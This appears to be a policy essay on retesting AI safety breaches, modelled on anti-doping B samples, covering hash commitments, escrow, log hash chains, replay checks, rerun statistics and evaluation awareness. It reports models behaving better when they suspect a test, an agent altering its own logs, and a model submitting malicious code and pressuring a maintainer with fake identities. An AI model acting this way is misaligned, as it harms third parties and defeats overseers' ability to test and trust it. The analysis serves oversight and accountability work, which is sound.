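The B bottle works because it meets three conditions. Its contents come from the same source at the same time as the A sample. Neither side can alter them without leaving a trace. Both sides accept that the two bottles hold the same urine, because the athlete divided it and closed the seals.

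Each condition rules out an easier alternative. Urine collected a week later might be clean because the drug had left the athlete's body. Someone could tamper with an unsealed jar in the laboratory's fridge. If staff filled the bottle where the athlete couldn't see, the sample might be genuine, but the athlete would have no reason to believe it was.

The keeper of the duplicate need not be neutral. In anti-doping, the laboratory keeps the B bottle in its own freezer, which is tolerable because the athlete can inspect the seal before anyone opens the bottle. In an AI dispute, the accused developer is more likely to hold the evidence, since it has the model.

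Files don't degrade the way urine can, and retesting a copy doesn't use up the original. But anyone who can edit a file can usually do so without leaving a trace in the file itself.

### Four things to seal

| Candidate | What it preserves | What a retester would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model | The instructions, tools and filters in use at the time |
| Full configuration | The system as it ran | The request and what followed |
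| Logs of the disputed interaction | The inputs, outputs and tool use, with times | A system to run again |
| Saved state of the test environment | The files, accounts and programs the model was working on | The model, and anything outside the environment, such as live websites |

Testing only a model's weights can lead to a false clearance or a false accusation. Suppose a model that manages a company's servers copies itself to an outside machine. Its system prompt told it to keep the service running whatever happened, and it had a tool that could log in to other computers. A tester who loads only the weights will not see the model copy itself, because it has no tool for doing so, and that result would clear the developer without good reason. If the deployed system instead had a filter that blocked such actions, a tester without the filter would report a breach that the real system could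 not have committed.

A duplicate therefore needs the system's full configuration. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) include easily forgotten items in that configuration, such as the software that retrieves documents for the model, the hardware, and the routing system that assigns requests to servers.

Logs differ from the other three because they are a record of the event, closer to the laboratory's documentation package than to the urine sample. They are very important because a model may not repeat what it did, but they are also the easiest of the four to falsify convincingly. Anyone can type a line of text, whereas Landis's accusers could not have changed the carbon-13 content of his urine that way.

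A snapshot is a saved copy of the state of the computers the model was acting on. If the tester takes one just before the run, a second run can start from the same state. This works well inside a closed test. But if the model attacked a real company's network, nobody will have taken a snapshot beforehand, and the company will have repaired the damage by then.

A sample bottle holds everything a laboratory needs, but the equivalent material for an AI system is usually split between two parties. The developer has the weights and most of the configuration, while an outside tester has the test environment and some of the logs. Each could suspect the other of altering its part, so it would make sense for both to seal what they have when the test starts, before either knows the result.

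### Model names do not identify a system

Most accusations will name a model, such as GPT-4o, but the name may not identify the system that misbehaved. Ristea and Mavroudis call a reference stable over a context if it refers to the same configuration every time. The context can be a period, a country, a group of users or some combination of these, so a name might be stable over an afternoon but not over a year. In their notation, the name *i* refers to the configuration *r(i; c)* on occasion *c*, and is stable over the context *C* if *r(i; c)* is the same for every *c* in *C*.

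If an AI system's name can stay the same while the system changes, an accuser may be right that a breach happened but have no way to find the system that committed it. An honest retest could then find nothing for at least three reasons: the accusation was wrong, the retest used a different method, or the developer had changed the system.

To see how stable real model names are, Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 responses from OpenAI's servers between 11 March and 10 May 2026, with 11,600 for each of six model names. Four of the names included a date, which is meant to pin them to a fixed version. The prompt, account and settings stayed the same, with temperature at zero. Each response came with a system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI attaches to identify the configuration that produced it.

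The most stable name, a GPT-4o version dated May 2024, produced 37 different fingerprints, and the least stable, GPT-4.1 without a date, produced 223. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name, so two responses picked at random under the same name from the two months would have had matching fingerprints less than one time in five. Ristea and Mavroudis concluded that none of the six names was stable enough to support a safety claim.

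This does not establish that the models' behaviour kept changing. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a new code might mean only that another type of server had answered. The study defines a reference as unstable when it leads to *materially* different configurations, which counting codes cannot establish. The names also cover only two model families from one company. The numbers do show that an outsider could not have confirmed that the system had stayed the same. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer interface leaves it out.

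In a clearer case of a model changing under a fixed name, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable in April 2025, and the company reversed it within four days. If a tester had accurately reported the flattery during those days, a developer who looked for it a week later might truthfully have reported finding none.

The case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, is closer to a red-line dispute. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI correct the problem. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the fix.

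The images were enough for regulators to see that something had gone badly wrong. But regulators would need the version number to test whether the fix worked, or to tell whether the fault lay in the model or in a missing filter. xAI would also need it to argue that a particular image had come from somewhere else. The company may well have internal records that settle this, but it would be asking its accusers to trust them.

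### How a commitment works

A commitment is the nearest digital equivalent of the seal on the bottle. The developer uses a public calculation to derive a short fingerprint from the content of its files and records it in advance. Anyone can later check whether the files still match the fingerprint, whereas only OpenAI knows what its codes mean.

1. The developer gathers every file in the configuration, including the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the serving software.
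2. It puts each file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 function gives 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line prompt or two terabytes of weights.
3. It lists all these strings, adds a long random number and hashes the list. The result is a single string for the whole configuration.
4. It sends that string to the other side or to a public register, which records the date.
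5. If a dispute arises, the developer produces the files and the random number, and a tester repeats the calculation. If the strings match, the files are the ones from that date.

A company can publish a hash of a model's weights, its system prompt and a secret random number without losing a trade secret, because the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. Changing one comma in the system prompt produces a completely different hash. The random number stops an outsider from confirming a guess at a short prompt by hashing it and comparing the results.

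To cheat, the developer would have to prepare two configurations with the same string, one incriminating and one not. With known methods, this takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years.

A hash contains none of the file, just as the seal on a sample bottle contains none of the urine, so if the developer deletes the weights there is nothing left to test. The developer might also leave a component off the list, and nobody watches them choose the files the way an officer watches a cyclist fill the bottle. A matching hash shows only that the files existed on the date the hash was recorded, not that they were running when the breach occurred.

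Timing matters for the same reason. The cyclist closes both bottles before anyone has tested either, but a developer would have time to replace its files if it committed to them only after an accusation. Commitments would therefore have to be automatic, with a new one at every change. Judging by the fingerprint counts, that could mean hundreds in two months, but most changes would affect only small files, and the developer could reuse the existing hash of the weights. Each log entry would also have to include the string of the configuration that produced it, or nobody would know which commitment to open.

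### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that people can copy and examine released weights without limit and that the developer cannot withdraw them. This makes a retest easier, because thousands of identical copies may already exist outside the developer's control, and both sides can compare hashes of their copies. If a developer replaced the file on its website, anyone who had kept the old one could detect the change.

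Even so, only the weights are easy to obtain. Another company may offer the model under its original name after compressing it to save money or removing its safety training. If that company's service crosses a red line, the published weights could help to clear the original developer, but investigators would have to get the relevant configuration from the company running the service.

### Who keeps the copy

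For models that run only on their developers' servers, someone has to keep the files.

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep a copy that matches its published commitment. If the developer later produces matching files, this proves that it has not altered them since the date of the commitment. The match does not show whether those files handled the disputed request, and the check is possible only if the developer still has the files and agrees to produce them. The technique is old and inexpensive, and programmers use hashes every day to check that a piece of software is the version they asked for. AI lacks a rule that requires developers to do this for whole configurations and sets out the consequences if a copy goes missing. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the EU's AI Act rests on the assumption that an audit stays informative until the provider declares a change, which makes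 it depend heavily on that declaration.

Escrow, in which a neutral body holds the copy, prevents the developer from losing or withholding it. The depositary can check the hash on arrival and again at the retest to prove that the copy hasn't changed. This doesn't prove that the deposited system was the one in use. Storing several companies' best models in one place could also attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. Encrypting the copy would reduce this risk. The developer, the accuser and the depositary could each hold a share of the key, with any two shares enough to open the copy. No party could then open it alone, and the developer could not block a retest by refusing to cooperate.

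The neutral body would also need to let the accuser test the model but not take it away. Brännvall and colleagues describe a secure processing environment, in which approved users work under logged access, cannot bring in outside data without permission, and can take results out only after a review. They study whether AI models and data sets reveal personal information, but the design would suit a retest quite well. In 2026 such environments exist for sensitive data, and escrow agents have long held source code for business customers. No established service seems to keep frontier models ready to run to settle disputes.

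Of the three arrangements, only attested hardware can prove that a particular answer came from a particular configuration. The model runs in a protected area of a chip, and the chip measures the weights and software as they load. The chip also holds a key that signs each answer, and a report from the hardware ties that key to those measurements. If the developer changes anything the report covers, the report changes too. An outsider can check the signature and the report without seeing the weights.

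However, the developer owns the chips that attestation relies on. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls its infrastructure from end to end, and a state accused of a breach might be in that position. Attestation is also the least mature of the three methods. They wrote that, as of May 2026, the key management it would need at commercial scale did not exist for AI systems. Researchers are working on an alternative, zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a given model produced an answer without revealing the model. Neither method stores a copy of the system. Attestation can identify which configuration to test, but someone must still have kept that configuration, so for a serious red line attestation would probably have to be combined with escrow.

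If the developer refuses to cooperate, outsiders can still send the system test questions and compare its answers with earlier ones. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a tool that tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy from eight questions. Noticing a small change within one model is harder than telling models apart. A developer that knows the questions can also train the new version to answer them like the old one, so Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly.

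### The bottles at Sochi

An accused party that controls the stored samples can tamper with them. McLaren (2016), in *The Independent Person Report*, found that Russia's sports ministry directed the swapping of urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and that the Russian security service (FSB) and the laboratory took part.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Olga Zaytseva v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2020) summarises McLaren's account of how the scheme worked. Before the Games, protected athletes filled drinks bottles with their own clean urine, which the FSB kept in freezers next door to the laboratory. When they gave samples during the Games, they secretly sent pictures of their forms so that staff could identify their anonymous bottles. Staff took the bottles out through a hole in the wall at night. An FSB officer had devised a way to remove the caps and put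 them back, and someone replaced the dirty urine with clean urine.

DNA tests could not expose the swap, because the urine did belong to the athlete but had been collected at a different time. An AI developer could do much the same by producing an earlier version of the model, saved before the dangerous behaviour appeared. That version would have the same name and style and give mostly the same answers, so checking for a general resemblance would not catch the substitution, but a dated commitment would.

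Salt exposed some of the swaps. The athletes' forms recorded the density of the original urine, and staff added salt to the replacement to match it. Sports Integrity Initiative (2018) compared the cases of Alexander Zubkov, a bobsledder, and Alexander Legkov, a cross-country skier. Two sets of experts found the salt level in Zubkov's sample physiologically impossible, while Legkov's samples had no such levels. This evidence existed only because someone had recorded the density when the athlete gave the sample. A tester could take the same precaution with an AI system by recording its answers to secret questions during the original test. Any substitute would later have to match those answers.

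Evidence from the bottles themselves took much longer to obtain. Three years after the Games, Champod (2017) reported in *Summary of the methodology development and the results obtained* that forensic scientists in Lausanne had searched inside the caps of 127 suspect bottles for marks. A tribunal was still deciding a case from the Sochi Paralympics in 2025, and it found that Nikolay Polukhin's sample had been the target of tampering, according to the International Paralympic Committee's *Sochi 2014 Paralympian Nikolay Polukhin Stripped of Medals* (2025).

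CAS required evidence that each athlete had personally committed a violation, so proof that someone had opened a bottle was not always enough to convict the athlete. According to Sport Resolutions' *CAS overturns life bans of three Russian athletes*, in 2020 CAS upheld a violation against the biathlete Olga Zaytseva but not against her relay teammates Olga Vilukhina and Yana Romanova, and it lifted all three life bans.

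Redesigning the sample bottle did not make it reliably tamper-evident. Days before the 2018 Winter Olympics, WADA (2018) confirmed that people could open some bottles of a new model by hand without leaving evidence, and recommended going back to the 2016 version. Hash functions have been much more reliable than bottle caps. But the FSB didn't need a general method for defeating caps, because it had a room where it could work on them undisturbed. A developer could work undisturbed in the same way in its own data centre.

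### The Moscow laboratory data

The other failure involved computer files, so it is the closer precedent for AI. The Moscow laboratory had been hiding positive results for years. On orders from the deputy sports minister, staff reported suspicious samples as negative and falsified the laboratory's database to match. In October 2017 a whistle-blower gave WADA a 2015 copy of the database, which still contained suspicious screening results that the laboratory had never followed up. WADA then made handing over the original data a condition of reinstating Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA.

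The Russian Investigative Committee, a police agency, had sealed the laboratory as a crime scene and controlled its data. Experts from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) finally copied 23 terabytes of the data in January 2019. In *WADA v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), a Court of Arbitration for Sport panel found that someone had deliberately altered the data in the weeks before the copying and while it was under way.

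On 17 December 2018, the day WADA's technical team travelled to Moscow for an earlier attempt, someone set the laboratory's system clock back to 2015. At least 450 backups disappeared, and a command overwrote the empty disk space so that nobody could recover deleted files. On 8 January 2019, someone set the clock back again, to 23 May 2015, and an older database replaced the current one. Someone then tried to restore the correct date but swapped the day and the month, setting the clock to 1 August 2019 instead of 8 January.

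Three athletes' records changed between two backups from that week. In one record, a suspicious testosterone ratio from 2013 had become an ordinary one. The 2019 copy also contained planted messages. Where the 2015 copy had a laboratory employee telling a colleague, "Tim, we will soon be giving it", the 2019 copy had a long message about faking dirty samples to get money from athletes. This fitted Russia's claim that the former laboratory director had been running an extortion scheme. WADA's experts recovered traces of the original message from deleted files. They also found that the altered messages had identification numbers out of date order, and that longer text had split into two pieces because it did not fit in the old space.

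The laboratory's system administrator said in a written statement that this was maintenance on an unstable system. Russian experts added that he had deleted the backups to free up space. But the disk was about 93% empty, and a technical report that RUSADA itself filed had found no signs of instability. He was not available for questioning at the hearing, reportedly because of pneumonia. RUSADA (2021) called the findings flawed and one-sided but did not challenge the award.

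WADA's case succeeded partly because a second copy of the data existed, dating from 2015, though it lacked the safeguards of a B bottle. RUSADA objected that nobody could verify where the copy came from, and WADA would not hand over all of it for fear of exposing a confidential witness. The panel therefore relied primarily on the recovered files and used the 2015 copy only as supporting evidence. It accepted the copy because WADA had held it since October 2017, well before the alterations. A hash published in October 2017 would have shown that WADA hadn't changed the copy since then, but not that the whistle-blower hadn't changed it earlier.

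### Logs in the hands of the accused

If the Moscow laboratory had sent WADA a hash of its database every night, comparing hashes would have revealed the alterations in minutes instead of after months of forensic work. A developer can protect its logs in a similar way with a hash chain. The software hashes each log entry together with the hash of the entry before it, so changing or deleting one entry changes every later hash. Every few minutes, it sends the latest hash to an outside body. That body records the time of receipt by its own clock, so the developer could not backdate a change by setting its system clock back to 2015, as happened in Moscow.

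The outside body would know that the log had changed, but would need a copy held by someone else to know what it originally contained. The service could give the user a signed receipt for each interaction, containing the full exchange and the hash of the configuration. The user could not edit the receipt without invalidating the signature, and the developer could not deny having issued it. This would be reasonably similar to filling two bottles from the same source at the same moment, but the receipt would omit anything the user never saw, such as commands the model ran on the developer's own servers. Encrypted records of those would have to go to a depositary.

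None of this helps if the log was false from the start. The Moscow staff entered false negatives while the samples were still fresh, and a nightly hash would have preserved them. Logging software might also omit a tool call, through a fault or by design. An AI agent with enough access to its developer's servers might edit the record before the next hash was sent. Attested hardware could reduce this risk if the logging program ran inside it, and records kept by others, such as a cloud provider or the victim of an attack, could expose some of the gaps.

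Missing evidence also has to have a consequence. WADA never alleged that RUSADA had touched the data, but the panel held RUSADA responsible for failing to deliver an authentic copy. The panel agreed with WADA that the system would be "toothless" if an agency could escape responsibility by blaming its government. It then imposed two years of consequences instead of the four WADA wanted, and WADA (2021) complained about the reduction.

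For AI, this rule would make a developer answer for its logs even if a cloud company lost them or a ministry seized them. That is harsh on a small company whose disk failed, and losing a log is different from crossing a red line. A milder rule would treat the loss as a separate breach and bar the developer from filling the gap with previously unseen files. In October 2019 the Russian side gave WADA a hard drive of newly found data that supported its account. WADA's experts concluded that someone had altered the files only days earlier.

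## Confirming behaviour that varies from run to run

If a tester loads an untouched copy of the model's whole configuration, kept by the developer, then repeats the test and sees no breach, the accusation may have been false or the model may misbehave only some of the time. When two bottles of the same urine give different results, the usual reason is that someone made a mistake or the drug degraded, but two runs of an AI model can differ without any error.

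### Replay, resampling and capability tests

Before testing, the two sides have to agree on what they want to know, because each question needs a different test. They could ask whether this model produced the disputed record, how often it behaves this way, or whether it can behave this way at all.

| Test | What the tester does | What it can establish | Red line it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Feeds the recorded interaction back through the model | Whether the record fits this configuration | A ban on an act, such as breaking into an outside network |
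| Resampling | Runs the same test many times, from the start or from a saved point | How often the behaviour occurs under those conditions | A ban on releasing a model that tends to do something |
| Capability test | Sets the task and gives the model every reasonable chance to succeed | That the model can do it, if it succeeds | A limit on ability, such as OpenAI's critical level of hacking |

A tester cannot rerun a past act and can only recheck the evidence for it. If a model attacked a hospital's network in March, the tester can replay the log and compare it with the hospital's own records. A clean run in April does not undo the attack. If the red line forbids the act outright, one authentic record of it establishes a breach, even if the model would rarely do it again. How often the model would repeat the act still matters for deciding what to do about the model.

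In a capability test, one genuine success is usually enough to show that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only mean that the tester gave it too little time or computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable a model appears to be. A developer rebutting a capability finding should therefore have to use at least as much computing power as the accuser did.

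### Why identical settings can give different text

The obvious way to check a record is to give the model the same input and see whether it writes the same text. The software draws words at random, but it generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the draws. Setting the temperature to zero, known as greedy decoding, removes the draws because the software then always picks the most likely word.

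Even so, the text may differ, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, and gets 100 again when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A language model does an enormous number of such additions for every word, and their order can vary between runs.

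One reason a model's behaviour varies from run to run is batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together. The number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, so one customer's request can alter the last digits of another's calculation. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few parts of the network, other customers' requests can also affect which parts a word goes through. Results also vary between chips and software versions.

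The last digits rarely matter unless two words are almost tied. But once the software picks a different word, everything after it may change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that ran one input through a large Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs.

He's work also provides a remedy, batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. The same model on the same chip and software then gives identical results every time, so a tester could run it once and look for an exact match. This is a good reason to store a few of the right chips along with the files. But the developer must already have been using such software when the disputed event happened, because switching it on for the retest would not remove the rounding differences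 in the original record. Commercial services also run on a mixture of chips and software, so testers will usually need a method that tolerates some noise.

### Checking a record despite the noise

Karvonen and colleagues developed one such method, called Token-DiFR. The tester feeds the whole record into the model, including the prompt and any tool results. At each position, the tester calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) the model should have picked next, given everything earlier in the record. One early difference therefore can't invalidate the rest of the comparison. The tester also doesn't need to attack anyone's network again, because the network's responses are already in the record.

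The calculation uses the way that most current software draws words. The model gives each candidate word *i* a score, *ℓᵢ*. The software adds a random amount, *gᵢ*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the word with the highest total. If the record contains word *a* but the tester's calculation favours word *b*, the gap is

(*ℓ_b* + *T·g_b*) − (*ℓ_a* + *T·g_a*).

Suppose the temperature is 1, the model scores "copy" at 1.5 and "stop" at 2.0, and the random amounts generated from the seed add 0.9 to "copy" and 0.1 to "stop". The totals are 2.4 and 2.1, so the record should contain "copy". If it contains "stop" instead, the gap between the two totals is 0.3, which is large if rounding normally changes scores by 0.01. The tester averages the gaps over many words and compares the result with the gaps that honest runs on different chips produce.

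In the Token-DiFR experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. When a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, Token-DiFR detected it within 300 tokens, scoring over 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of honest from dishonest text and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, but it could when the tester used the same hardware and software as the provider.

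These results are promising, but Karvonen and colleagues judged detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, whereas WADA wanted its growth hormone limits to wrongly flag only one clean athlete in 10,000. A long log might allow a much stricter cutoff, though that would need testing. The experiments also used fairly small models that wrote chat answers of up to 512 tokens, and an AI agent's log may be far longer.

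Other methods have the provider save a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations while it writes. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) reports that its fingerprint detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives, and needed 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues object that its single cutoff for all models misses small changes such as compressed weights. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression from two tokens.

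However, a fingerprint of this kind does not prove that the model chose the words. A dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the real model and save the resulting fingerprint, which would match perfectly. Token-DiFR makes this harder because it also checks each word choice against the seed.

A log can fail a replay even if no one has altered it. A fault in Anthropic's servers once stopped them for weeks from picking the most likely words, so users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters. Anyone who replayed a log from that period on a working server would have found large differences and might have suspected forgery. A failed replay is therefore a reason to investigate the server as well as the people who kept the log.

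A developer can also cheat in a way that passes a replay. If a model misbehaves in a fifth of runs, its developer can hide one of them by rerunning the prompt with new seeds until it gets a clean run, usually within one or two attempts, and filing that log instead. Every word will match in the replay because the model did write the substitute. To rule this out, someone has to fix the seed before the run, or the user has to keep a signed receipt of the original exchange. Zero-knowledge proofs would not solve this problem, and they are still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a mid-sized model would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

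### How many runs are enough

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of AISI's 43 runs of a hacking test (21%). Suppose a developer accused on the basis of such a result asks for ten more runs and all ten are clean.

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 9/43, ten clean runs will happen about 10% of the time even though nothing has changed. A tester needs thirteen runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour again.

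But 43 runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 36%.

| True rate | Chance that ten reruns are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1% | 7 |
| 21% | 10% | 13 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A careful tester would plan for the low end of the range and do at least 29 runs. Retesting for rare behaviour gets expensive quickly, especially if each run takes an agent several hours. It may still be worth doing, because if customers run a system a million times a year, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs will occur about 10,000 times.

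These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the rate is the same in each, but neither is guaranteed. If a model creates a fake account on a live website, the account may still be there in the next run. The rate may also depend on which server handles the request. Suppose a faulty filter lets the model misbehave in 42% of runs on half of all days and never on the others. The average is still 21%, but ten reruns on the same day will all be clean about half the time instead of a tenth of the time. Spreading the runs over several days and resetting everything between them would help.

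The tester also has to count the right runs. AISI ran the same challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. The combined rate of 8% is an average across those models and would badly understate the rate for Mythos 5. The starting point matters too, because a model that resumes from a saved point just before a breach has already taken most of the steps towards it, and will probably commit it more often than a model that starts from the beginning.

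A retest will often find a lower rate of misbehaviour even if both sides are honest, because people make accusations after alarming results, and some of those results are partly bad luck. A model with a true rate of 10% has only about a 2% chance of misbehaving in nine or more of 43 runs. But if testers examine hundreds of models and accuse only the worst performers, they will accuse some models like that one. In another 43 runs, those models will misbehave about four times on average. The drop would not show that the first tester exaggerated or that the developer quietly fixed the model.

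### What "confirmed" should mean

A single run is too little evidence to overturn a finding or establish a tendency. For a rule about tendencies, the parties need to agree on a maximum acceptable rate, much as WADA sets a decision limit. They could then call a finding confirmed only if the retest shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above that maximum.

Suppose they choose 5%. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% would misbehave in five or more of 43 runs about 6% of the time, which is slightly too often for 95% confidence. It would misbehave in six or more only 2% of the time, so confirmation requires misbehaviour in at least six of the 43 runs. Nine is comfortably enough, because a 5% model would reach nine or more in only about one in 4,300 such sets of runs.

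The same standard should apply to a result of "not confirmed", which should mean that the retest shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of the behaviour is below 5%. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

| Runs in the retest | Confirmed | Inconclusive | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 6 or more events | 0 to 5 | Impossible |
| 100 | 10 or more | 2 to 9 | 0 or 1 |
| 200 | 16 or more | 5 to 15 | 4 or fewer |

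Even 43 clean runs out of 43 are inconclusive, because a model that misbehaves in 5% of runs will produce that result about 11% of the time. This is less harsh on the developer than it may seem, because the developer can ask for more runs. It takes 59 clean runs to rule out a 5% rate at 95% confidence.

A retest of 43 runs can also fail to confirm a correct accusation. If the true rate is 21%, there is a 9% chance of five events or fewer, which is too few for confirmation. With 100 runs, the chance of getting fewer than the required ten events is well under 1%.

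The tester should analyse the retest results separately from the original ones. Suppose there were nine events in the 43 original runs and none in the 43 retest runs. Combined, nine events in 86 runs would still be enough to show a rate above 5%, so the tester would count the finding as confirmed even though the retest produced no events. Pooling all the runs may give the best estimate of the rate if the conditions were the same, but it does not test the original finding a second time.

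The parties also need to decide beforehand when to stop testing. A tester who can keep adding runs until the results suit them has the same advantage as a laboratory that can repeat the B analysis without giving a reason. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. A similar tool could save a lot of money in a dispute, but both sides would have to accept its settings before the first run. The thresholds in the table would also need adjusting, because they assume a fixed number of runs.

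An inconclusive retest resembles the atypical finding in Peter Bol's B sample. The accuser has to prove its case, so a charge that the model has a dangerous tendency should probably fail. But the developer shouldn't be able to announce that the retest cleared the model, and a separate charge based on an authentic record of one forbidden act would be unaffected.

### When the model recognises the test

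A model may behave better if it suspects a test, a problem that doesn't arise with urine samples. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3, the text in which the model reasons before acting. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

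A change of that size could decide a case. Suppose a model misbehaves in 24.2% of ordinary runs but only 13.2% of runs in which it is free to notice the test. The chance that a 43-run retest confirms the finding, by producing at least six events, then falls from about 97% to 51%.

Newer models seem to think often about whether they are being tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they expected.

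A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as usual, so the 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 would have misbehaved in 96% of those runs if it had felt unobserved. Anthropic's own audit found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A tribunal would need that estimate to know how far to discount a clean retest.

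Reading the chain of thought won't always reveal the problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor was slightly worse at identifying evaluations but much more likely to disclose its awareness.

Awareness of being tested does not always improve behaviour either. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied Qwen3-32B's responses to a set of risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. A retest that looks like a test of hacking ability could therefore produce more breaches than the original, and the developer would have a fair complaint.

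A frozen copy of a model can't have become better at spotting tests, but its surroundings may have changed. If the original breach took place on the live internet, repeating it there would put more people at risk, so the retest has to use a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges for AISI. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes this might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it suspects that someone is testing its conduct.

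The same study shows why a developer should not be allowed to substitute a newer model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test (a test of conduct rather than skill), which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore concluded that they could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

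Testers can try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by dampening the internal activity associated with it. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), when Anthropic did this to a model that had almost never misbehaved in tests, the model misbehaved more. Apollo Research argues that outside testers need the access to do the same. The accused developer could reasonably reply that a model with altered internal activity is no longer the system it released. Zhuang and Aranguri found that the same overall reduction in awareness can have quite different effects on behaviour, depending on which kind of awareness remains.

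A sensible compromise would be to retest the model both as released and with its awareness of being tested suppressed. If it behaved well in the first condition but badly in the second, the bad result would not prove a breach, but it would be a good reason not to treat the good result as clearing the developer. The tester could also decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that did this with one frontier model. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

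## The July 2026 UK incident, re-run by the tester and the developer

After Mythos 5 acted against real people during a hacking test in July 2026, AISI and Anthropic each re-ran parts of the case and published their results on 23 October. Nobody designed the re-runs as a confirmatory test, but together they resemble an A and B test and are probably the closest precedent for using one to investigate an AI breach.

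### What AISI found

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a trial of two simulated computer networks, in which seven models made 122 attempts to find a hidden piece of data. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. They then reviewed the transcripts of what each agent wrote and did, and found 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

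In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the task by permitted means and turned to an unrelated open-source project. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, but the model kept trying until it used up its allowance of text. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

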